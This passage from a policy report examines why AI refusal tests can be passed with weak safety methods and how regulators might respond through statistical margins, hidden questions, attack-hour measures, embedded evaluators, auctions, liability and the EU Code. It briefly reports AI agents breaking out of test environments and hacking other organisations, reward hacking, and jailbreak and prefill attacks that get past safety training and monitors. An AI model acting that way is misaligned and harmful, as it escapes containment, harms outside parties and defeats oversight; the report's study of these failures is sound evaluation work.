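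Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found that even ordinary safety training carried over fairly well to outside tests. They took three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safety training had been removed, and retrained them on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same question. The average rate of harmful answers on three outside tests fell from 85 to 23.5 percent.

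They then changed only how the training used the examples. They sorted the pairs by difficulty, treating a pair as easier when the model's own answer was already closer to the safe example than to the unsafe one. They trained the model in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones, with each stage building on the model the previous one produced. This cut the rate of harmful answers on the outside tests from 23.5 to 9.9 percent. Across five kinds of jailbreak, the average success rate fell from 37.4 to 20.9 percent.

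Switching from the ordinary method to the better one made little difference on the test drawn from the same source as the training data. The score, which was how often the model gave the safe answer a higher probability than the unsafe one, rose from 86.2 to 88.0 percent on average. A developer choosing by that score might not have switched, even though the better method took no more training steps and matched the ordinary one's results with three quarters of the data. The benefit was much smaller for models that still had their original safety training, because they gave few harmful answers to begin with.

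### What decides the size of the gap

Breadth of training data seems to matter most consistently. When Chen and colleagues let their agents optimise only one test per fault, the improvement didn't generalise. Kutasov and colleagues found that even superficial variety helps. They kept the requests in existing chat exercises on harmful requests unchanged, but added more varied system prompts and descriptions of software tools the model never needed. The model then improved somewhat faster on the agent dilemmas, probably because the plain chat format was no longer a reliable cue.

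In Kumar and colleagues' data, models also gave harmful answers more often in categories of harm with few training questions. After ordinary training, they did so on 29.7 percent of test questions in categories that each made up less than 5 percent of the training questions, such as malware, compared with 16.5 percent in the others. The improved method reduced these rates to 7.5 and 4.4 percent, so a better method can partly make up for a shortage of data.

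How deeply a method changes the model also matters, since ordinary safety training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer. Kumar and colleagues measured how much training reduced the likelihood of each token in an unsafe answer. From the 20th token to the 100th, their method's effect was 2.7 times as strong as that of ordinary training. That should help when an attacker supplies the opening words of a harmful answer. On one model, Qwen3-8B, such attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time after ordinary training and 23.5 percent after theirs. The reasons in Anthropic's advice data may work similarly, by changing how the model reaches a decision as well as the decision it gives.

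The gap also tends to grow with the distance between the test and real use, but distance is hard to define. Cisco (2026), which sells security products for AI, found that a seemingly small change, splitting an attack over several messages, lowered attackers' success rate by as much as 35 points on some models and raised it by as much as 55 on others, so single-message scores were no substitute for testing whole conversations.

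The distance between training questions and outside questions depends on more than how different they look. In Kumar and colleagues' study, a classifier could distinguish the outside test questions from the training questions almost perfectly, yet the training still prevented most of the harmful answers. Training on advice about a power grid improved an AI's decision about whether to blackmail an engineer, though the two situations look nothing alike. Writing requests in a letter code preserved their meaning exactly but undid much of the effect of Gemini's safety training. Nobody yet has a measure of distance that would have predicted all three results.

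## Designing tests that are harder to pass with a weak method

Without a measure of distance, a regulator can't calculate how broad a test has to be, but it can still change the test so that a weak method is less likely to pass. These changes fix different faults, and some make another fault worse.

### A margin for luck

The easiest fault to fix is luck. Suppose a test has 300 questions drawn at random and a 95 percent bar, so a model passes with 285 refusals. If the model refuses a share *p* of such questions in the long run, its chance of passing is

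Σ C(300, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from 285 to 300

where C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* questions out of 300. For the model that refuses 93 percent, the rough odds given earlier are exactly 10.3 percent on one try and 41.8 percent for the best of five.

The regulator could instead require enough refusals to be 95 percent confident that the model's long-run refusal rate is above the threshold. A model whose long-run rate is exactly 95 percent must then have at most a 5 percent chance of passing. Such a model refuses 291 or more questions 6.5 percent of the time, and 292 or more 3.4 percent of the time, so the pass mark must be 292, or 97.3 percent of the questions.

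| Long-run refusal rate | Passes with 285, one try | Passes with 285, best of five | Passes with 292, one try | Passes with 292, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10% | 42% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 57% | 98% | 3% | 16% |
| 97% | 98% | Over 99.9% | 45% | 95% |
| 98.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

The higher mark almost eliminates lucky passes by the 93 percent model, but it also fails the 97 percent model more than half the time, even though that model is above the threshold. More questions would fix this. With 3,000 questions, the developer needs to score only about 95.7 percent, and the 97 percent model is almost certain to pass. Retakes weaken the guarantee, since a model at exactly 95 percent has a 16 percent chance of passing at least once in five tries. A regulator that allows five tries should require 294 refusals on the shorter test.

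A margin in effect raises the threshold for the developer, who has to aim for about 98.5 percent to be fairly sure of passing a 300-question test. The developer may reach that score by making the model refuse harmless questions more often or by extending a filter, as in the earlier invented example.

A margin doesn't make up for a narrow test. If a model refuses all 300 questions, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that it would refuse at least 99 percent of questions from the same source, but the result is no evidence about questions from other sources. Ten times as many plain English questions would not have revealed Gemini 3 Flash's weakness to requests written in a letter code.

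In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list what else must be true for a passed test to be good evidence of safety. They write about tests of dangerous abilities, but the list also applies to tests of refusals. The testers must have thought of all the relevant threats, used tasks that are a good stand-in for the dangerous ones, and tried hard enough to bring out the worst the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for AI systems that act on their own and might find routes to harm that no human considered.

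### Hidden questions

Hiding the questions is the obvious way to stop a developer from preparing only for the test, but it can backfire. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses the analogy of police and speeding drivers to work out when it's better to announce what a test covers.

Suppose the police can watch only some stretches of a road. If drivers know which ones, they slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they don't know, they face a small risk of a fine on every stretch, and they slow down along the whole road if that risk outweighs what they gain by speeding. Otherwise they speed everywhere, and the police would have done better to announce where they were.

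The same reasoning works for a chatbot. Say there are *n* kinds of dangerous request, the regulator can test *k* of them, a developer pays a penalty *F* for each tested kind on which its model fails, and protecting the model against one kind costs *c*. If the regulator announces the *k* kinds, the developer protects against those as long as *c* is below *F*. If the regulator hides them, the developer protects against all *n* kinds when

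*c* < *F* × *k* / *n*

and against none otherwise.

Suppose a regulator tests 5 of 20 kinds of request, and the penalty for failing a test is 10. If the regulator hides which kinds it will test, the expected penalty for ignoring any one kind is 2.5. A developer that spends 2 per kind on protection will then protect against all 20, compared with only 5 if the regulator announces the tests. But a developer whose cost is 4 per kind will protect against nothing if the tests are hidden, and against the 5 tested kinds if they are announced, so secrecy is worse for that developer. Lazear's main result is that incentives have to be more concentrated when the people facing them have high costs, and that regulators can concentrate them by announcing exactly what the test requires.

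A regulator can also announce a pool of topics and hide which ones it will test. If it tells the second developer that the 5 tests will come from a pool of 12 topics, the expected penalty for each topic rises to about 4.2, and the developer protects against all 12. That is better than either full secrecy or full disclosure. But the regulator has to guess the developer's costs to choose the size of the pool, and one pool can't suit both a giant company and a start-up.

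The regulator could change the topics in the pool from one round to the next. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best with intermittent periods of unusually heavy surveillance. Rotation might work better on AI developers than on speeding drivers, because a driver can speed again as soon as the police leave, while a model trained to refuse one kind of request mostly keeps that training when the regulator moves on to another. But a developer that relies on filters could loosen them between rounds, so the regulator would still need to repeat old topics occasionally.

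This model assumes that protecting against each kind of request takes extra work. That is roughly true of a keyword list, but safety training sometimes carries over to requests the developer never considered. Hiding the test topics should therefore make general methods more attractive relative to piecemeal ones.

Hidden questions make a test harder to pass with a weak method only if they differ from the public ones. All three methods in the earlier invented example met a 95 percent bar. If 30 percent of the hidden questions come from outside the familiar range, the filter scores 88.2 percent, safety training 91.8 and the most robust method 95.8, so only the most robust method passes. If all the hidden questions come from the same source as the published ones, the three methods score the same as before, and keeping the questions secret prevents only memorising.

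### What secrecy costs

Test questions are fully hidden only until they are first used. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers receives every question the tester asks and can keep a copy, so for the next round the tester has to either trust the company not to look or write new questions. Good questions are expensive, as O'Brien and colleagues' biology tests were. The need for new questions also conflicts with the demand for a bigger sample, because a test of 3,000 questions uses up ten times as many as a test of 300.

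Questions can also leak because someone sets out to get them. Steven Levitt and Brian Jacob studied cheating by schoolteachers and found that stronger incentives for high scores made unscrupulous teachers more likely to obtain exams illegitimately before the test date, according to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*. A developer whose whole market depends on one exam has a much stronger incentive than a teacher. Attackers also target the organisations that hold the questions. In 2026 attackers stole a key from the evaluator METR that gave access to public models, and others later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either case.

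Critics usually call secret tests unfair because a developer can't plan for a requirement it doesn't know, or contest a failure without seeing what it got wrong. The company in Hangzhou passed its second audit by "guessing and adjusting," which probably improved its score but wouldn't tend to make a model safer.

Much of this objection applies more to secret rules than to secret questions. A regulator can publish the list of topics, the grading instructions and some sample questions, as most school exam boards do, and release questions once it stops using them. It could also let an independent reviewer see the failed answers on appeal. Even with these measures, a grader will sometimes be wrong about a question nobody else has examined. A licence to sell shouldn't depend on two or three disputed answers, which is another reason for a large sample.

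### Counting the attacker's hours

A pass rate gives every question the same weight, but an attacker needs only one that works. A test can also measure how long skilled people take to break the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, records how much expert time its staff need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. For biological misuse, finding such a jailbreak took about 10 minutes on the first model and more than 7 hours on the second. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

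Setting the threshold in hours of resistance to attack would change the developer's choice a lot. A filter that handles 96 percent of questions is good enough to meet a pass rate, but attackers would focus on the remaining 4 percent, so including more words for the questions the filter already handles would gain almost no time. This measure also has no maximum, unlike a pass rate, so a developer whose model holds out for 70 hours can show that it is better than one that holds out for 7.

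It is expensive to measure, though. Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, on average once every *T* hours. The chance that they find none in *h* hours is

exp(−*h* / *T*)

To be 95 percent confident that *T* is above the bar, the regulator needs about three times as many hours of failed attacks as the bar. A bar of 7 hours would take 21 hours of expert work, which is easy to arrange, but a bar of 500 hours would take about 1,500. The 1,736 hours of attacks on Anthropic's newer classifier system, which produced no universal jailbreak, would support a bar of roughly 580 hours. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real attackers learn as they go and run out of easy ideas, so they don't succeed at a steady rate.

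The result also depends on who is attacking. An expert who has just broken a similar system may need an hour where a newcomer needs a month. Better automated tools could cut the time for everyone, so a figure from one year may be too high the next. The figure also measures only the time to find the first jailbreak. If the finder posts it online, the next person needs only minutes, and users' protection then depends on how quickly the developer blocks it.

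A developer that fails such a test might patch only the jailbreak that the testers found. If the same testers then try the same ideas again, they will take much longer to break the model, even though it isn't much safer. A retest needs different attackers, or at least attackers who start from the patched jailbreak and look for similar ones. The regulator also has to limit wrongful refusals, as it does with a pass rate.

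A simpler version gives attackers a fixed amount of time and reports what they find. METR did this with the systems that two companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system in early 2026, and later a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks on OpenAI's. Both exercises revealed several new vulnerabilities. A fixed period is easy to budget for, and a list of specific vulnerabilities is more useful to the developer than a number. But the number of vulnerabilities found in three weeks is a poor basis for a pass mark, because it depends so much on who the attackers are.

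Measuring attack effort seems most suitable for the few dangers where one success could be disastrous, such as help with a biological weapon. Most of the harm from abusive language or bad medical advice comes from ordinary users who aren't trying to break the safeguards, so a pass rate on realistic questions is cheaper and better reflects that harm. AILuminate's separate grades with and without an attack are a reasonable compromise for these cases.

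### Raw model or finished service

The regulator also chooses the point of measurement. Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of forbidden questions on its own, and a filter catches 80 percent of those it would have answered. The finished service refuses

1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96 percent

and meets a 95 percent bar, but the raw model fails badly.

If the developer is going to release the weights, only the raw model matters. Testing the raw model just as it is released is still too weak, because users can also fine-tune it. A model protected by circuit breaking might pass that test, then fail after a company fine-tunes it on its own documents. A better test would let the testers fine-tune the model for a set number of steps before measuring its refusals. This would favour data filtering, which held up longest under this kind of attack. The regulator has to run the test before release, because nobody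 can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

For a service that runs only on the company's servers, testing what users get makes more sense than testing the model's raw output. Under a raw-output rule, such as the one behind China's 90 percent rate, the developer in the example would have to train the model from 80 to 95 percent and would get no credit for the filter. If it then dropped the filter to save money, its users would be slightly worse off, at 95 percent instead of 96, despite the developer's heavy spending. Keeping both would raise the figure to 99 percent if the filter still caught 80 percent of the remaining failures. It would probably catch less, because the questions that are hardest for the model tend to be hard for the filter too.

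Hosted services complicate testing in two ways. The company may sell business customers access with some filters switched off, in which case each version needs its own test. Someone may also steal the weights and run the model without filters. A regulator worried about theft could set a high threshold for the service with its filters and a lower one for the model without them, so that filters count toward passing but aren't enough on their own. The right level for the lower threshold depends on how likely theft is and how dangerous the model would be without protection.

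To judge that danger, testers need a version of the model without its safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators models without safety training, and the ability to fine-tune them, while the public gets only monitored access. Testing these models shows how much harm the safeguards must prevent. A weak filter may be acceptable on a model that knows little about weapons but not on a very capable one. Such testing requires the developer to hand over its most dangerous version, which few will do unless the testers work on the company's premises.

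### Testers inside the company

In autumn 2026 two companies began letting testers do that. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". The six-person team has company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement with METR and three others: Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit that investigates model behavior; and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal activity.

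The main argument for embedding external evaluators is that a test of the finished model comes too late and covers too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before selling it. It gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaching Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, much earlier in development than any final test. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place a model runs.

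Inside access also makes a weak method harder to hide. An outsider sees a score of 98 percent, while someone with the training data can check whether the developer trained on near copies of the test questions. Transluce will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests and how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task was for). An evaluator who can read the test, the training records and the failed runs might find a test's gaps sooner than IIHS did, since IIHS had to crash the other side of the car to find out what its test had missed.

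How much of this reaches the public depends on the contract:

| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence |
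| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, a handful of models, some internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal activity during training | Some findings public, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

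Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) lists examples of Anthropic's preset categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

Redaction can still remove most of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026),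 METR's central estimate was about double the earlier rate, though METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust, but this is still better than taking the company's word for it, because METR saw the evidence and could state that some of it was missing.

The work took METR the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, and about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. That is a small effort for a company of Anthropic's size. But few people have the skills to do it, and a regulator couldn't demand it from every small developer with a chatbot.

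OpenAI's terms are tighter. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The terms also ban publishing results about internal-only models. This is the most serious limit, because Apollo's main argument for embedded evaluators concerns models the public can't yet use.

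Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them a retreat from Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access, and compares Goodfire's part to contract work. Under Apollo's terms, which the essay quotes, OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits in public as essential. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had used that right by 4 December to say that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models could act against users or whether safeguards would detect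 them doing so.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. Some METR staff also have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and an auditor with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

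The point about authority is the strongest. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and they can make it change its practices, while METR can only publish its findings. The staffing problem may ease, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A critical report from a respected evaluator would also hurt a developer's reputation with customers and legislators. But none of these agreements ties a release to what the evaluators find, so a developer that preferred the cheap method could still release its model despite their objections.

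## Rules that reward more than a pass or examine the method

A harder test changes which methods pass, but it still gives developers no reason to do more than pass. A rule can give them one by rewarding better results, requiring them to explain how they got those results, or making them liable for harm the test missed.

### Grades instead of a pass

Crash ratings are the best-tested example of rewarding more than a pass. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has no power to ban a car, yet 13 manufacturers changed their vehicles' structure after it added a test.

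AI systems and their developers are graded too, but the grades have fewer consequences. MLCommons withheld the names of the systems it graded for performance under attack, so no developer could use a good result to win customers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the safety policies of eight named companies, including Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud, with the EU's Code of Practice. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also publishes overall scores based on expert assessments. Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these grades changed a developer's choice of method.

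Developers can also game a grade. In the earlier invented example, the extended filter would get a better grade than the most robust method, even though the filter works on far fewer requests outside the test.

The regulator's best response is to grade something other than the official score. Rewarding each percentage point of success on a held-out test that resembles real use has the same effect as raising *λ*, the share of the harm that the developer bears. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm would choose the most robust method if each point earned it more than about 0.35 units.

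### An auction for safety

Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose making developers compete for the reward. They first prove that under a plain threshold every developer either stops exactly at the bar or stays out. Their auction then adds a prize:

1. The regulator announces a safety bar, a date when passing models can go on sale, and a premium for safer models, such as a tax credit or faster review.
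2. Each developer decides how much to spend on safety, or stays out.
3. Developers submit their models, and the regulator rejects any below the bar.
4. The regulator pairs the remaining models at random. Both models in a pair can go on sale, but only the safer one earns the premium.

Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers don't get back what they spent. A developer's best spending is

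*p* + *vF*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *F*(*z*) d*z*

where *p* is the cost of reaching the bar, *v* is what the premium is worth to that developer, and *F*(*z*) is the share of competitors to whom it is worth less than *z*.

Suppose developers' valuations of the premium are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The formula then becomes *p* + *v*². A developer that values the premium at 0.4 spends 0.16 more than passing requires. It wins four times out of five, so its expected winnings are 0.32 and its expected net gain is 0.16. A developer that values the premium at 0.1 spends only 0.01 extra, so the auction does little to improve the models of developers that place little value on the premium.

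Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction increases compliance by 20 percent and participation by 15 percent compared with a plain threshold. Both figures come from calculations with assumed values for the premium and market access, and no real firm took part. The 20 percent refers to spending on compliance, so safety may not rise by the same amount. Participation rises because some developers will enter for a chance at the premium even though a pass alone isn't worth the cost to them. Participation hardly changes if the threshold is very cheap or very expensive to meet.

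The researchers assume that a safer AI system always costs more. To check this, they trained image classifiers on photographs of faces. As they raised the minority group's share of the photographs from 5 to 50 percent, a measure of unequal error rates fell from 22.55 to 9.38. This supports the assumption for one kind of fairness, but Anthropic's newer filter was cheaper than its old one and appears to be at least as robust.

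A bigger problem is that the auction needs a truthful safety score. The model assumes that the developer's and regulator's test data come from the same source, and that one number measures compliance. Without a better score, the extended filter would beat the most robust method here too. Bornstein and colleagues leave realistic scoring to future work, but suggest that audits and the threat of legal action could keep developers honest.

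Random pairing can also be unfair, since the second-safest model may be paired with the safest and lose. The regulator could repeat the pairing many times and split the premium according to wins, or pay by rank, so that the median developer gets half of it. No regulator appears to have tried any version of this auction on AI.

### Making developers bet on their own models

A developer usually knows far more about its model than the regulator does, and it may still submit a model that is below the threshold in the hope of passing by luck. If the chance of passing is one in ten, trying is worthwhile whenever access to the market is worth more than ten times the cost of an attempt.

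In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) replace the pass with a bet. The developer pays an entry fee and gets a licence for a share of the market. The share depends on the test results, up to a cap. The regulator offers only licences that are worth no more than the fee, on average, to a developer whose model breaks the rule. Such a developer can't expect to profit from entering, so it stays out.

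In one version, the licence is worth

min(*C* × Π(1 + *b*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ − *τ*)), *R*)

where *C* is the fee, *R* the cap and *τ* the bar. For a refusal test, *h*ᵢ is 1 if the model refuses question *i* and 0 if it answers. The developer chooses the size of its bet, *b*ᵢ, before each question.

Suppose the bar is 95 percent, the fee is 10 and the cap is 100. A developer that always bets 0.63 gains about 3 percent with each refusal and loses 60 percent with each failure. If its model refuses 294 of 300 questions (98 percent), the licence's value reaches the cap. If the model refuses 279 (93 percent), the licence is worth almost nothing. Betting less wouldn't make the 93 percent model profitable, because any bet on it loses money on average.

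Singh and colleagues point out that excluding non-compliant developers doesn't by itself reward the others for exceeding the threshold. Exclusion does reward them if better results always make the licence more valuable. In this example, a model that refuses 97 percent would typically earn a licence worth about 43, even with the best bet for that model, so its developer has a reason to improve it.

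The method works perfectly only if nobody can combine models that break the rule into one that meets it. A minimum refusal rate satisfies this condition, because mixing two chatbots that refuse too little gives another that refuses too little. A limit on the gap between groups doesn't satisfy it, because software that picks at random between a model biased towards men and one biased towards women may have no gap overall.

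Singh and colleagues tested their idea on simulated data and bird photographs. Nearly all the waterbirds in the training photographs appeared against water, so an ordinary image classifier learned to rely on the background. A second classifier, trained to do well on the unusual photographs too, quickly earned the largest possible licence, while the ordinary one never recovered its fee. Almost all of the difference came from hard cases such as waterbirds on land.

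The test must include hard cases, because a developer whose filter reliably passes a narrow test would bet heavily on it and win, however badly the filter worked elsewhere. Betting discourages developers from relying on luck, but the regulator still has to write a broad test. A large fee could also exclude small companies with good models. No regulator seems to have used this design for AI either.

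### What the EU Code asks of a safety method

The EU has gone further in regulating the method itself. The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, and the people who led its drafting expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. CSET calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that signing is voluntary and that a company can comply with the AI Act in other ways.

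The *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". A company must also consider how it releases the model, so it couldn't rely on filters for an open-weight model.

The Code requires companies to add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for the chance that the model becomes more capable after the test, that the testers didn't bring out everything it can do, or that someone gets around the safeguards. This covers much more than the statistical margin for a lucky score, but the Code doesn't specify how large it must be.

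The chapter's introduction comes closest to addressing the choice between cheap and robust methods. It says companies will often need at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A developer using the cheap method therefore has to show that it is good enough, and a score just above a threshold would rarely be sufficient evidence.

Rules about methods tend to go out of date. The Code partly avoids this by listing eight kinds of safeguard, including data filtering, output filters and refusal training, only as examples. The state of the art also changes without anyone amending the text, and companies get credit under the Code for cheaper methods that work equally well. This flexibility makes the Code vague. Each company first decides what "sufficiently robust" means, and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, then decides whether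 it agrees.

The Code is also largely a process rule, so a company could respond with good paperwork and weak safeguards. METR's template offers example language and placeholder sections. But some of the required paperwork would be awkward for a company with a weak method. The company must describe each safeguard's limitations, state the conditions under which its safety argument would fail, and supply at least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also record why it chose its method. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

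Whether anyone acts on these reports depends partly on staffing. When the Code came out, its drafters supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

### The first enforcement cases

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission first used these powers in October, when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after agents from both companies had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations.

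*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. The outcome is uncertain because the Act exempts research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to incidents like these. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could still treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment.

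These cases concern how companies contain models during testing, so even a large fine would not settle how robust a chatbot's refusals have to be. There is no evidence yet that the Code has made a developer replace a cheap safeguard with a better one.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. An AI developer would have to argue that people can't use its chatbot to build a weapon, and defend each step of the argument, instead of reporting that the chatbot refused 96 percent of questions.

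A keyword filter might pass the test, but the developer would need to claim in its safety case that attackers won't use synonyms. A reviewer could disprove that in minutes. A developer that used data filtering could claim instead that the model lacks the dangerous facts, and support this with results from fine-tuning attacks. It would still have to address the possibility that a user supplies the facts in the prompt.

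OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor. In November OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and required reviews, one before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

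OpenAI is applying the idea to itself. It writes the argument and decides whether to accept it, and nobody has published evidence that the process changed its choice of safety method. A company that wants to release a model will probably find its own argument persuasive. An outside reviewer with the right to challenge the argument would help, especially if the release required the reviewer's agreement.

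### The duty to consider a better alternative

US employment law more directly makes firms compare compliant options. In a disparate impact case, the worker first shows that a hiring test puts a group at a disadvantage. The employer can answer that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by identifying another test that would serve the employer's needs with less discrimination but that the employer refuses to adopt.

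Suppose a vendor has two equally accurate hiring models. Black applicants pass at 0.82 times the rate of white applicants under the first model and 0.95 times under the second. Both models satisfy the four-fifths guideline, so it gives the vendor no reason to prefer the second. The duty to adopt a less discriminatory alternative does give the vendor a reason, because an employer that knowingly keeps the first model could lose in court.

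Under a similar rule for AI safety, developers would be judged on whether another method that passes the test is more robust at a reasonable cost. The result would depend on what "reasonable" means. In the invented example, moving from the filter to safety training costs 2 units and prevents 12 units of harm. Moving from safety training to the most robust method costs another 5 and prevents another 11. Developers would have to choose the most robust method if the rule required every step that prevents more harm than it costs, but they could keep the filter if they only had to adopt alternatives that cost no more.

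US courts have applied this duty to hiring for decades, but nobody seems to have applied it to refusal tests. Its main weakness in hiring is that the worker has to find the alternative, usually without access to the employer's models and data. A safety regulator could instead require developers to submit a comparison of the main known methods. The comparison would need a held-out test so that a developer couldn't search for the test on which its favourite method looks best.

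### Reports and repeat tests after release

No test before release covers everything, so some rules make developers look for failures afterwards. Companies that sign the EU Code must report a serious incident within a fixed time of learning that their model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
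| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The report must explain what the company knows about the chain of events. A later report must analyse the cause, including any safeguards that someone bypassed, so officials could learn which methods fail in practice. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts and found that between 70 and 91 percent, depending on the type of risk, agreed that sharing information about incidents and security threats would effectively reduce that risk. The actual effect has not been measured.

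A developer can report only the incidents it notices, so one that looks harder will have more to report. The Code therefore tells companies to check outside sources such as police and media reports, and states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Companies must also update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as models that haven't changed. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety argument, it must repeat the full risk assessment before releasing the change. This should stop a developer from passing a test with a strict filter and loosening the filter a week later. But running the same narrow test again would achieve little, so the update needs to include what attackers and users have discovered since the last one.

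### How much liability would change the choice

Incident reports also make it easier to hold developers liable, which raises *λ*. In the invented example, the developer switches from the filter to safety training when *λ* reaches 1/6, and to the most robust method when it reaches 5/11.

Suppose a court makes the developer pay for all the harm that victims can trace to its model, and the developer bears no other cost when the model fails. If victims can trace 20 percent of the harm, *λ* is 0.2. Delay reduces *λ* further, because at an interest rate of 10 percent, a payment due in five years costs the developer 62 percent as much as one due today.

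| Harm traced to the developer | *λ* and choice if it pays at once | *λ* and choice if it pays after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20, safety training | 0.12, filter |
| 50% | 0.50, most robust method | 0.31, safety training |
| 80% | 0.80, most robust method | 0.50, most robust method |

Slow courts and untraceable harm can therefore lead the developer to choose the same cheap filter it would choose without liability. Courts could counter this by awarding damages greater than the harm in the cases that succeed. If victims can trace 20 percent of the harm and cases take five years, damages would have to be about 3.7 times the harm to make the most robust method the developer's best choice. Better record-keeping might get the same result less drastically by raising the share of harm that victims can trace.

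Neither solution works if the developer can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose it is liable for all the harm but can pay at most 10 units before going bankrupt. The filter would then cost it 11 in total, safety training 13 and the most robust method 15, so it would choose the filter even if the courts worked perfectly. Compulsory insurance could help, because the insurer would pay the claims and would want to know how robust the method was before setting a price, much as car insurers pay for IIHS's crash tests. But an insurer can also go bankrupt, and it has little data for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened.

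Courts have long held manufacturers liable for dangerous products, but how that liability applies to AI developers is much less settled. As Mobley v. Workday shows, it can take a long case just to establish whether the software company is responsible.

### Bans on designing for the test

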